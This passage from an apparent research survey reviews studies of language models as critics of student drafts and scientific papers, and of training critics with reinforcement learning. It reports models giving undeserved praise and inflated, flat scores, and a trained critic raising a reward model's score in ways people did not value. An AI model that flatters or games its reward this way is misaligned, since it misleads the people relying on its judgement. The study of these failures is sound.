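A classroom study in Hong Kong comes closer to the vague feedback of critique B. In *Stretching AI's reach*, Lo, Wong and colleagues examined GPT-4 Turbo's feedback on 37 university students' draft reports, each about 1,500 words long. The model commented on nine aspects of each report, from the introduction to the references, producing 333 comments.

About 90% of the 333 pieces of feedback combined praise with criticism. Two of the researchers checked each piece against the report it assessed and judged 14% inaccurate. More than half of the 333 gave no example from the text, although the prompt had asked for examples of strengths and weaknesses.

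When the model gave accurate feedback with an example, the example usually supported praise rather than criticism. Of 127 such pieces, 69% illustrated only a strength, 22% only a weakness and 9% both. Only about 12% of all the feedback was accurate and showed the student an example of something wrong.

Many of the errors were also undeserved praise. The model often stated that citations were consistently formatted when they weren't, and it praised one report's formal tone although one paragraph was extremely informal. Its wording closely followed the marking guide, which described only top-level work because the system had been better at telling good reports from bad ones that way. A model that borrows phrases from such a guide will tend to produce praise, even if it has no tendency to flatter.

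Lo and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences also contributed, but they didn't test this. The prompt had asked for feedback that encourages students. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, and GPT-5.2's stronger results on shorter essays suggest that newer models may not share its vagueness. No one seems to have done a comparable count of the examples a current model gives for its praise and criticism.

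### What students do with the feedback

Ratings of a comment can't show whether it helps anyone write better. *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* (2026) has data on 28,977 pairs of school drafts and revisions, with the revisions written after feedback from both a language model and a teacher. Teachers' grades rose from an average of 75.2 to 80.3 after revision. A second attempt would probably have improved the essays anyway, so this gain doesn't measure the effect of the feedback. The language model also inflated its scores, giving the drafts an average of 80.7 and the revisions 85.8, more than five points above the teachers both times.

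*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 354 students in an economics course. Eleven teaching assistants gave feedback on essay drafts, some with suggestions from GPT-4o and some without, and the two groups switched for the second essay. The teaching assistants decided which suggestions to use, edit or ignore, so students never received unchecked AI feedback.

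Students whose assistants had the suggestions wrote better revisions. Their average score rose from 47% to 69%, while the other group's rose from 50% to 67%. After allowing for differences between drafts, students and assistants, the benefit was about five percentage points, a medium-sized effect. But the two groups did about equally well on a later test of the same economics, so the better revisions may not have reflected better understanding.

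GPT-4o also scored the essays, using the same marking guide that was used to produce the suggestions. This could favour students who had followed them. In a check of 60 essays, its judgements matched a human expert's about 85% of the time, which makes the result credible but doesn't rule out some bias. People graded the test without knowing who had received which feedback, and the results showed no benefit.

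The records also show which suggestions the assistants used. Each additional criticism they adopted from the AI was associated with a final score about half a percentage point higher, while adopting its praise had no detectable association with scores. The researchers didn't randomize these choices, so other differences between essays could be responsible. Still, the pattern fits with students revising in response to the substance of feedback rather than the praise around it.

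The marking guide gave GPT-4o a list of points to look for, such as whether the student had explained who pays a tax, so it didn't have to work out what mattered in the essay. Even so, the assistants overruled 11% of its judgements on whether an essay had met a requirement.

The assistants also rewrote suggestions that were too general. One student had called almond milk and oat milk "substitutes" when the guide required "substitutes in consumption". GPT-4o generated a question about the relationship between the two products. The student might have thought the essay already answered it, so the assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?" When a student had misunderstood a whole concept, assistants sometimes replaced several of the AI's detailed comments with one comment about the concept.

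## Tests on reviews of scientific papers

Scientific referees write many critiques, and some conferences publish them. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, keeps its reviews on a public website, even for papers it rejects. Three or four people usually review each paper, and each gives a score as well as comments. Researchers can have a language model review the same paper and compare its review with the human reviews.

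In 2026 another AI conference, AAAI, gave every submission to its main track one clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) describes this pilot as the first large-scale use of AI-assisted peer review in the field.

Human reviews are an inconsistent standard, though. Fichtl and colleagues compared each referee's list of weaknesses with everything the other referees said about the same paper. On average, a referee raised 27% of the others' points at ICLR and 14% at the journal *Nature Communications*. A model that misses most of one referee's points may therefore do no worse than a second referee.

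### High marks and flat marks

For *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) had GPT-4o review 540 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, without telling it to be lenient or harsh. They avoided GPT-5 because its training data might have included the real reviews. On papers without detectable AI writing, GPT-4o's scores averaged 1.6 points higher than the referees' on a ten-point scale. In a separate sample of accepted papers, the gap was 0.7 points.

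The researchers then used one human review of each paper to measure the paper's quality, and compared the remaining human marks with GPT-4o's. The model gave almost every paper between 6 and 7, whatever its quality. A mark above 5 favours acceptance at ICLR, so GPT-4o would have accepted papers that people rejected. Its marks differed most from the human marks on the weakest papers.

The lack of variation is a worse fault than the generosity. Suppose a critic's mark $m$ depends on the mark $q$ that a paper deserves:

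$$m=a+bq$$

Here $a$ is a fixed bonus and $b$ is how much the critic's mark rises for each extra point the paper deserves. A generous critic might have $a=2$ and $b=1$, so papers deserving 3 and 8 get 5 and 10. An editor who knows about the bonus can subtract it. A flat critic might have $a=6$ and $b=0.1$, so the same papers get 6.3 and 6.8.

In principle the editor could also correct the flat critic's marks by calculating $q=(m-a)/b$, but dividing by 0.1 multiplies any random variation by ten. If a critic's marks vary by half a point from one attempt to the next, the editor's estimate is off by half a point for the generous critic and by five points for the flat one. Arithmetic can therefore correct for generosity, but it can't recover the information missing from the flat critic's marks, which is most of it.

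People who use a model to help write their reviews seem to correct much of this. Sharma and colleagues identified such reviews by their vocabulary and compared them with unassisted reviews of the same papers. For papers written by people, scores in the assisted reviews were only about 0.24 points higher. Some of these reviewers may have formed their own judgement and used the model only to write it up.

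The researchers also gave GPT-4o the human reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide which to accept. It chose 44, all of them among the 107 that the conference had accepted. The model was therefore strict when referees had already listed the faults, although it had been lenient when it had to find them itself. A general reluctance to give bad news doesn't easily explain this difference, which suggests that GPT-4o's generous marks came at least partly from not finding the faults. However, it could also have relied on the referees' own marks, so the comparison isn't a clean test.

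Newer models differ widely in this respect. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 and two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, review 50 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026.

| Reviewer | Average mark | Accepted minus rejected papers | Correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 1.53 | |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.9 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

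All three models gave inflated marks, but GPT-5's still gave some indication of which papers people preferred. The other two models' marks varied little. Part of the inflation may come from the prompt, which described a ten-step scale while the conference used six steps (0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10). That mismatch can't explain the correlations near zero.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, used the six-step scale and more recent models. They selected 300 ICLR submissions, matched by topic. A third had been rejected, a third accepted as posters, and a third accepted as talks ("orals"), which only a small share of accepted papers receive. They removed any sign of the decision and switched off web search. The table shows the median marks.

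| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average per paper) | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models generally scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones. Gemini resembles the generous critic in the example above. Its median score for each group was at least 1.5 points above the human referees', but was still higher for accepted papers than for rejected ones. It gave 16 of the 100 rejected papers an 8, which means "accept, good paper". GPT-5.4 and Claude showed no detectable inflation. Their scores for rejected papers and posters were close to the referees', and they scored the best papers lower than the referees did.

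None of the models distinguished papers accepted as posters from those accepted as oral presentations, and none ever gave a 0 or a 10, though human referees used both. The test favoured the referees, because the conference bases its decisions partly on their marks, so those marks are bound to match the decisions to some extent. Averaging several referees' marks also produces in-between values such as 5.33, while each model had to pick one of six numbers. Even so, a critic that never gives a 10 can't single out an exceptional paper.

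### What the marks respond to

A critic's scores can vary from paper to paper and still depend on the wrong qualities. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes whole research papers, and matched 100 of its papers by topic with 100 written by people. The system made up plausible results instead of running experiments, and the researchers stopped it from claiming larger improvements than the matching human paper had reported. The revised version of the study used GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as reviewers.

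All three gave the machine-written papers higher marks, by 0.14 to 0.33 points on average. Many papers lay close to the cut-off, so even small differences could affect acceptance. Gemini would have accepted 71% of the machine-written papers and 47% of the human-written ones.

People didn't share the models' preference for machine-written papers in the cases the researchers checked. Thirteen annotators with graduate training compared 15 pairs without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the machine's in 33.3%. But these were the 15 pairs in which the models had favoured the machine's paper most strongly, so they were likely to include the models' worst mistakes. The result doesn't show what people would have thought of the other 85 pairs.

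Sharma, Joachims and Dean also saw apparent favouritism towards AI-written papers, but it mostly disappeared once they accounted for quality. AI-assisted papers were more often weak, and AI-assisted reviews were lenient to weak papers whether or not AI had helped write them. This leniency would narrow the gap in marks between weak and good papers, but it wouldn't by itself put the weak ones ahead, so something else probably contributed to the result in *LLM-REVal*.

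Writing style is one possible explanation. When Li and colleagues had a model reword 40% of a human-written paper while keeping its content, the average mark rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The machine-written papers also had shorter sentences and a more varied vocabulary.

Subject matter also affected the models' marks. Li and colleagues took papers that mainly expose a failure or risk, such as bias in a model or a way around its safeguards, and paired them with papers that proposed a new method and had received the same human marks. The models marked the critical papers 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. The researchers speculate that training towards positive answers caused the gap, but they didn't test this.

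### Praise, evidence and stock complaints

Fichtl and colleagues also counted endorsing phrases in the text of the reviews, such as "highly recommend", "suitable for publication" and "significant contribution". The prompts didn't ask for a decision in words on whether to accept a paper.

| Reviewer | ICLR reviews with an endorsing phrase | *Nature Communications* reviews with one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 47 of 50 (94%) | 30 of 31 (97%) |
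| Qwen3-VL | 21 of 50 (42%) | 22 of 31 (71%) |
| GPT-5 | 16 of 50 (32%) | 3 of 31 (10%) |
| People | 44 of 192 (23%) | 20 of 96 (21%) |

Llama praised almost everything. One of its reviews ended with 64 consecutive short sentences of praise, including "The study has been well-designed and well-executed." GPT-5 gave praise about as often as human reviewers did at ICLR, and less often than they did at the journal. Its ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for the human ones, so it had far more opportunity to include praise. The journal papers were all later published, so endorsing them was often correct.

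GPT-5 also referred to specific parts of the paper far more often than human reviewers did. Its average ICLR review contained about 113 references to numbered figures, tables, sections and equations, compared with 28 for Qwen, about one for a human reviewer and fewer than one for Llama. The prompt told all three models to cite evidence from the paper, which Llama rarely did and GPT-5 did to excess. These counts don't show whether the cited material supported the reviewer's point, but an author can look up the references and check.

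Llama's reviews were full of stock complaints. One review included the sentence "The paper could benefit from a more comprehensive analysis of hyperparameter sensitivity," which means that the authors should test how much their results depend on the settings they chose. The same sentence would fit nearly any machine-learning paper. Fichtl and colleagues searched for several such complaints. Each appeared in 9 to 37 of Llama's 50 reviews, in 0 to 8 of GPT-5's reviews, and in no more than 14 of the 192 human reviews.

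These models received the same papers and instructions, yet one produced something like critique B and another something closer to a very long critique A. The failure therefore comes from particular models and how their developers trained them, and isn't inherent to AI reviews.

GPT-5 was also reasonably good at prioritizing serious criticisms. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to sort the human referees' criticisms by seriousness. GPT-5's reviews contained 46% of the essential criticisms, which a paper has to answer for its conclusions to hold, but only 12% of the minor ones. Llama's reviews contained 22% of the essential criticisms and Qwen's contained 26%.

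GPT-5 covered so much partly because it made more points. Its typical review made 36 separate points, compared with 11 in a human review, and when the researchers adjusted for that difference, its coverage was about the same as a person's. An author has to work out which of the 36 matter. Some of the points that no referee raised may be valuable and others may be wrong, and comparing the review with human ones doesn't show which are which.

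A model that grades reviews can easily miss these differences. GPT-5, acting as judge, gave the human ICLR reviews 3.5 out of 7, Qwen's 5.8 and its own 6.7. Yet the scores Qwen gave papers had almost no relation to whether they were accepted, and its reviews praised more points than they criticised.

People were also more specific than the models in a test on published research. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) used confidential reviews of 58 journal articles by staff at the University of Sheffield's information school. The school uses these reviews to decide which work to enter in Britain's national research assessment. The researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, a smaller version of it and Gemini 2.0 Flash to score the same articles, 30 times each, on the national assessment's four-point scale.

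Gemini was an extreme case of a critic whose scores hardly vary. When it read the articles as PDFs, it gave a 3 in 1,657 of 1,740 attempts. Averaging 30 attempts revealed small differences, and the averages of all three models correlated moderately with the school's ratings. But the correlation was about as strong when the models saw only the title and abstract. A score can thus follow quality to some degree even when the model hasn't examined the methods, so GPT-5's correlation of 0.62 at ICLR doesn't by itself show that it found the right faults.

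Two of the researchers then read the human and machine reviews of 15 articles side by side. The machine reviews covered broad matters such as sample size and how far the results would generalise, while the human reviewers named concrete problems and drew on knowledge of the field. One human reviewer wrote that an article's findings might be useful where the study took place but were unlikely to matter elsewhere. ChatGPT's review of the same article used the phrase "falls just short of world-leading significance", which came from the assessment's official criteria in the prompt.

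Some of the models' criticisms can't have come from reading the papers. Given only an abstract, ChatGPT made the stock complaint that the study should have said more about its participants and how it coded its data, which the full article did.

Langfeldt and colleagues offer an explanation for the high marks other than politeness. Authors present their topic as important and their results as useful, and a model that depends on the paper for its information has little basis for disagreeing. A referee who thinks the topic is trivial is relying on the views of a field, which the paper doesn't contain. Imitation training has the same difficulty when a critic's judgement depends on facts outside the work.

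The Sheffield models are old, and plain prompting isn't the only way to get a review from a model. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists review models that developers fine-tuned on expert reviews, partly because prompted models were too positive and generic. It also lists models that developers trained by reinforcement learning.

### Finding planted contradictions

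Because referees agree so little, Teo and colleagues used a planted-error test instead. They made 1,164 altered copies of 257 papers from five AI conferences and planted one contradiction in each copy.

The contradictions also had to differ in severity. When the researchers let a model change sentences at random, it sometimes reversed a claim in the abstract and sometimes altered a trivial setting. They therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro draw a map of each paper, with its claims, evidence and methods as points and the relations between them as links. The severity of a contradiction depends on its distance from the paper's main claims:

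$$d(v)=\min_{m\in M}\ell(v,m)$$

Here $v$ is the statement they changed, $M$ is the set of main claims, and $\ell(v,m)$ is the number of links on the shortest path between $v$ and a main claim $m$. A contradiction of a main claim has distance 0 and counts as the most serious. GPT-4.1 then wrote one contradiction for each distance in each paper. For a paper about defending an image model against attack, it wrote at distance 0 that the defence didn't work, and at distance 3 it changed some numerical settings.

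Distance is only a rough guide to severity. In the tutoring report, the main claim, "tutoring raised marks", is at distance 0. The higher marks of the tutored pupils might be at distance 1, and the statement that both groups sat the same test at distance 2. Yet changing that last statement would invalidate the conclusion. Models found fewer contradictions as the distance grew, which shows that distant contradictions are harder to find. Teo and colleagues take this as support for their grading, but it doesn't show that distant contradictions matter less.

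The table gives the share of contradictions that each kind of review identified, according to another model, o3, acting as judge.

| Review | Distance 0 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, GPT model, shortened paper | 15% | 8% | 4% | 3% | 6% |
| Same system, Claude Sonnet 4, no shortening | 35% | 23% | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| Three-step reading, Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 32% | 20% | 14% | 28% |
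| Four three-step reviews combined | 73% | 47% | 32% | 27% | 41% |

In a check, the judge recognised about 87% of the contradictions that a review really had caught, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. Some of the distant contradictions may also have been impossible to find, because if a paper gives a setting only once, a reader has nothing to compare the altered number with.

Changing the model more than doubled the share of the most serious contradictions found, although the Claude version also saw text that the first version cut off. The next comparison is more informative because the model stayed the same. In the three-step version, Claude outlined the paper, then reread it closely and noted doubtful points before writing a review. It found 61% of the most serious contradictions, compared with 35% with the simpler system. Combining the three steps in a single prompt worked almost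 as well, so the benefit came mainly from telling the model to understand the paper before judging it.

Claude could therefore find many contradictions that its ordinary reviews left out. Its three-step reviews missed some too, but four attempts together found 73% of the most serious ones, so one review often included a contradiction that another had missed. An author who receives a single review can't conclude that the model was unable to find a fault just because the review doesn't mention it. Claude may even have found some contradictions and then left them out, since the last step was to pick only a few points for the review.

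The prompt for the best system asked Claude to be a "caring mentor" with a supportive tone, to concentrate on major problems, and to check whether the evidence supported the claims. Unlike in the cover-letter study, the instructions asked for kindness from the beginning, and the reviews still found far more contradictions than the alternatives did. The same prompt without the request for kindness might have done even better, but nobody tested it.

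*LLM-REVal* contains another sign that criticisms vary from one review to the next. Li and colleagues had a model revise papers in response to machine reviews, then had the revised papers reviewed again. Of the complaints that appeared only in the first review, 174 could have been resolved by rewording, but human annotators judged that the revision had resolved only 81 of them. The other 93 disappeared even though the problem remained, assuming the complaint was valid to begin with. Scores also rose. An author who took the second review as proof of improvement would often have been mistaken.

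Teo and colleagues didn't count false accusations, and a critic that writes four reviews has more chances to make them. In a small trial, they had researchers submit their own papers to the full system and rate its comments. The researchers agreed with 92% of the strengths they rated and 68% of the weaknesses. Some of the disagreements were probably due to the system's mistakes, but authors also have a motive to reject criticism and accept praise.

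Real errors were much harder to find than planted ones. Teo and colleagues ran their system on 211 papers that their authors had withdrawn after discovering a mistake. It raised a similar concern in 26% of them, and the exact problem in 16%. The other three systems raised a similar concern in 5% to 18%. Most of the papers were in mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for machine learning. It also did worse on longer papers. The authors' explanations for withdrawing were often too vague to match against a review. In one case, they cited a flaw in "Lemma 9". The review called the proof of Lemma 9 unconvincing, but the judge didn't count this as an exact match.

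## Training critics on the errors they find and the repairs they produce

If imitation teaches the phrasing of criticism before its content, developers could instead reward a critic for correctly judging whether work is right, or for giving advice that leads to a better revision. This is easiest to try in mathematics, because a program can check both the judgment and the revision.

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first trained a critic by imitation. They had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model criticise solutions to maths problems, and discarded critiques that reached the wrong verdict, broke the instructions or risked giving away the answer. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on the roughly 10,000 that remained, then tested it on solutions to the 2025 AIME, a difficult American maths competition for school students.

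The fine-tuned critic judged 80.6% of solutions correctly, compared with 51.8% for the same model before training. But when the original model used the critic's advice to revise its solutions, its accuracy rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. About 14% of the solutions were right before revision, so if the test used a representative sample, a critic that rejected every solution would have scored about 86%, higher than the fine-tuned critic.

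Tang and colleagues found that the critic often reached the right verdict through flawed reasoning. It tended to point to an error and then offer a vague suggestion or restate the problem, much like critique B's advice on methodology. But a model had written the training critiques, and they were about mathematics, so imitation can produce empty advice even without polite human examples.

Training on human examples can lead to the same result. For *IntelliAsk* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that referees had asked about scientific papers. The model picked up the referees' phrasing and tone, but its questions remained shallow, poorly reasoned and loosely connected to the paper.

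### Rewarding verdicts and repairs

Tang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with two rewards. The first pays 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

$$R_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\hat c=c\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the solution is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\hat c$ is the critic's verdict on the same scale. The second reward is the share of revised solutions that reach the right answer, but it pays only when the critic has correctly rejected a wrong solution:

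$$R_r=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{m}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[y_i=a] & \text{if }c=0\text{ and }\hat c=0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In this formula, $a$ is the right answer, $y_i$ is the answer in revision $i$, and $m=8$ is the number of revisions. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The total reward is $R_j+\lambda R_r$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight on repairs. With $\lambda=1$, a critic that rejects a wrong solution and gives advice that fixes it in three of the eight revisions earns $1+3/8=1.375$.

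Generating revisions takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained the critic on verdicts alone for 600 steps and then added the repair reward for another 300. They also continued training a copy of the critic on verdicts alone, to separate the effect of the repair reward from that of longer training. The table shows the original model's accuracy after one round of criticism and revision.

| Training of the critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
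|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Imitation | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Imitation, then verdicts | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| The same, with more training on verdicts | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| The same, with more training on verdicts and repairs | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

On the 2025 AIME, accuracy rose by 2.7 points after the researchers added the repair reward, but 1.1 of those points would have come from longer training anyway. The verdict reward had a larger effect than the repair reward, although it gave no credit for advice. One reason is that the model revised only the solutions the critic rejected, so a more accurate critic sent fewer correct answers back for revision.

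The critic also seems to have read the solutions more closely. Its average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, and it became better at finding the step where a solution went wrong. On ProcessBench, a test of that skill, it scored 68.0 out of 100, compared with 49.7 for the untrained model. The reward didn't specify where the errors were, but the critic apparently had to learn to locate them to judge whole solutions reliably.

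The repair reward had mixed results when Tang and colleagues repeated the training with a stronger reasoning model of the same size. It raised the model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 55.1% to 56.3%, but the other two scores fell from 73.5% to 72.8% and from 80.4% to 80.3%. The benefits were also smaller outside mathematics. On difficult science questions, advice from the fully trained critic raised the weaker model's accuracy only from 19.5% to 20.0%.

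### Why repairs alone are a poor reward

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the repair reward is enough to train a critic, using a small model on school maths problems. It might be enough, since good advice seems to require a correct verdict. One version of the reward gave 1 whenever the revised answer was right. Another gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, but only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right.

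The first reward made the critic too cautious, so it helped preserve right answers but did little to correct wrong ones. The second made it too aggressive. It helped repair more wrong answers but still caused some right ones to be changed to wrong ones. Under each reward, the critic got better at judging one group of answers and worse at judging the other.

A small example shows how the rewards can produce this. Suppose a critic sees 100 answers, 80 of them right, and can't tell which. If it tells the model to change every answer, the model fixes 6 of the 20 wrong ones and spoils 16 of the 80 right ones.

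| Result of urging a change | Number of answers | Effect on first reward | Effect on second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer repaired | 6 | +6 | +6 |
| Right answer spoiled | 16 | −16 | −3.2 |
| Total | 22 | −10 | +2.8 |

Neither reward trains this critic to find faults, because the first teaches it to leave everything alone and the second to object to everything.

Xi and colleagues also tried subtracting the original answer's correctness from the first reward, so that the critic was rewarded only for improvement. The critic still became too cautious. That makes sense, because the original answer is fixed before the critic starts writing. The subtraction takes the same number off the reward for every possible critique, so it doesn't change which critique gets the highest reward.

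To fix this, they trained the critic first on verdicts, then on repairs while still rewarding correct verdicts. In the second stage, they also penalized it for drifting too far from the first-stage critic. For Qwen2.5-7B, the full method improved results by 9.02% on tasks like those in training and by 5.70% on other tasks.

### Comparing revisions when there is no right answer

A program can't check a summary or a piece of advice against an answer key. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* describes a method called RCO, which compares revisions with the original instead. A model revises its answer several times using the same critique, and a judge model decides whether each revision is better than the original. The critique's reward, which the researchers call its *critique utility*, is the average result:

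$$CU(c)\approx\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}PS(y_j,y_0)$$

Here $c$ is the critique, $y_0$ is the original answer, and $y_j$ is one of $M$ revisions. The preference score $PS$ is 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the original. If the judge prefers three of five revisions, ties one and prefers the original to the other, the critique's score is $3.5/5=0.7$. The researchers used five revisions for each critique and had the judge compare each revision with the original in both orders.

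For comparison, they also trained critics on the same judge model's picks of the better critique in each pair. GPT-4 assessed the resulting revisions in five kinds of task, from conversation to programming. The table shows, for two of the five critics, how often GPT-4 preferred the revision to the original, counting ties as half.

| Critic | Before training | Trained on preferred critiques | Trained on preferred revisions |
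|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 70.8% | 72.3% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.8% | 72.9% | 84.3% |

The other three critics also did best when they trained on revisions. A model's opinion of a critique therefore seems a poor guide to whether the critique is useful. However, the two methods also used different training formulas, which may explain part of the gap. When models revised their answers without an outside critic, the revisions won 72.6% of the time. Llama 2's critiques before training did not improve on that rate.

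The method still depends on the judge's preferences. If the judge gives higher scores to text with headings and lists, a critic can earn reward by telling the writer to add them.

A reward based on rewriting also favours critiques that point out faults rewriting can fix, but the most serious fault in a piece of research is often one that it can't. In the tutoring report, a model following critique B can add references and shorten the conclusion, and a judge may well prefer the result. A model following critique A can't give the pupils a new test. The most it can do is withdraw the conclusion, which may make the report look weaker.

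### Rewarding priority directly

Another approach is to score the critique without revising anything. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth did this for story feedback in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*. They used the human ratings from StoryFeedback to train three reward models. One predicts priority, or whether a critique addresses the story's biggest problem. The others predict specificity and actionability. The total reward is their average:

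$$R=\frac{r_{\text{priority}}+r_{\text{specificity}}+r_{\text{actionability}}}{3}$$

In training, the critic writes eight critiques of the same story. The procedure compares each critique's reward with the average for the group and makes the better ones more likely:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{standard deviation}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

$A_i$ is positive for a critique that scores above the group's average and negative for one below it. Nobody has to supply a reference critique or a revised story. But the critic can learn which problems to prioritise only if the reward model's scores reflect that priority.

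The reward models' predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.87 for specificity, 0.65 for actionability and 0.54 for priority. The predictions therefore accounted for about 75% of the variation in specificity ratings but only 29% of the variation in priority ratings (the squares of the correlations). When Stahl and colleagues tested the models against new raters, the correlations fell to 0.53 for specificity, 0.42 for actionability and 0.35 for priority.

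The most important quality of a critique, naming the biggest fault, is thus the hardest to reward. A small model can recognise a specific critique by its references to characters and events, but it can't tell whether a critique names the biggest fault without identifying that fault itself. People also disagree about which fault is biggest, which limits how well any model could predict their ratings.

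Five people with writing or editing experience then rated 600 pieces of feedback from 1 to 5. The feedback came from Gemma 2 9B before training, two trained versions of it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Critic | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Overall constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma before training | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma, all three rewards | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
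| Gemma, actionability reward only | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

Training on all three rewards made the feedback easier to act on, but people rated its priority almost the same as before. The reward model's priority score, however, rose from 0.67 to 0.93 out of 1 on the StoryFeedback stories, and by less on two other story collections. The critic had apparently learned to raise the score in ways that people didn't notice or value. The human ratings were already high but could still have risen somewhat, since the version trained only on actionability reached 4.45.

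Stahl and colleagues also trained a version on priority alone. Its priority score rose to 0.97 on StoryFeedback, but a panel of three larger models ranked it last of eight versions on two of the three story collections. People did not rate this version.

The actionability reward may have succeeded because of what the StoryFeedback raters were asked. They judged whether following the feedback would make the story better, so the reward model was in effect predicting whether a repair would succeed. Fixing a trivial fault can't improve a story much, however clear the feedback is. This is only one possible explanation, and the raters agreed only modestly with each other (0.31).

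### What to reward in a scientific review

Reviews of scientific papers also have no answer key, and researchers have tried very different substitutes for one. *REMOR* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2025) used classifiers to sort a review's sentences by type, such as criticism, praise, suggestions or remarks on methods. The reward combined the share of each type with a measure of how much the review's wording overlapped with the paper's.

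This reward depends on whether a sentence is a criticism, not on whether the criticism is right, so a false claim about the comparison group would count as much as a true one. In the version that weighted every element equally, praise also counted as much as criticism. That version's reviews scored 0.47 for praise and 0.27 for criticism in a comparison with other systems.

The researchers based a second version of the reward on people's choices between pairs of reviews. Out of a total weight of about nine, overlap with the paper's wording got 8.67 and criticism got 0.01, the minimum they allowed. Overlap scores are usually small, so the weight exaggerates their influence, but they still dominated the reward. The trained model wrote long, repetitive reviews. The low weight on criticism fits the evidence that raters don't reliably reward it, although there were few votes and the weights predicted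 them only moderately well.

Taechoyotin and Acuna thought the equally weighted version wrote better reviews. Both versions earned more than twice the reward of human reviews, but they had been trained on that reward. No independent readers compared the reviews.

In a later system, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026), in *REM-CTX*, gave the critic descriptions of the paper's figures and an assessment of its novelty. They rewarded it for agreeing with that material:

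$$\text{agreement}=\frac{\text{number of relevant sentences that agree}}{\text{number of relevant sentences}}$$

A review with four sentences about novelty scores 0.75 if one of them disputes the assessment, and deleting that sentence raises the score to 1. During training, criticism was the only part of the reward that declined, and it tended to fall as praise and agreement about novelty rose. Giving a critic extra information can therefore make it less critical if it is rewarded for agreeing with that information.

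The cause is uncertain because criticism was also competing with eight other measures of quality. The agreement reward may not have worked as intended, since the full system scored 0.56 for agreement about novelty, while a version without either agreement reward scored 0.58.

### Scores and checklists

The closest thing to a checkable verdict on a paper is the score that referees gave it. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, rewarded their critic for coming close to that score:

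$$R_{\text{score}}=\exp\left(-\frac{(s-\hat s)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the referees' average score, $\hat s$ is the critic's, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the reward falls as the two move apart. An exact match earns 1. Training with only this reward and a check on the review's format led to generic reviews. Another model rated them 3.96 out of 5 for depth of analysis and 3.90 for usefulness for revision, compared with 3.99 and 3.97 after training by imitation alone.

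Rewarding critics for their verdicts improved their advice in mathematics but not in peer review. A critic may have to find the error to know that a maths solution is wrong, but it can estimate a paper's score from general signs of quality. Many papers' scores are also close together. When Zeng and colleagues trained a critic by reinforcement learning without imitation first, it gave almost every paper a score of about 6.

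Adding a second reward improved the results. This reward was 1 if a judge model preferred the critic's review to a reference review and 0 otherwise. With the two rewards weighted equally, the ratings rose to 4.18 for depth and 4.12 for usefulness. The scores also correlated more strongly with human scores, at 0.63, up from 0.34 after imitation. However, only models rated the text of the reviews.

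A checklist written for each paper can give the judge more information to base its assessment on. For *ACTREVIEW*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected referees' criticisms and the authors' replies, which often show how to fix the problem. They used GPT-5.4 to turn about 40,000 of these exchanges into statements of a weakness and suggestions for revision. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate the results, and report that it could still produce "fluent but generic" feedback.

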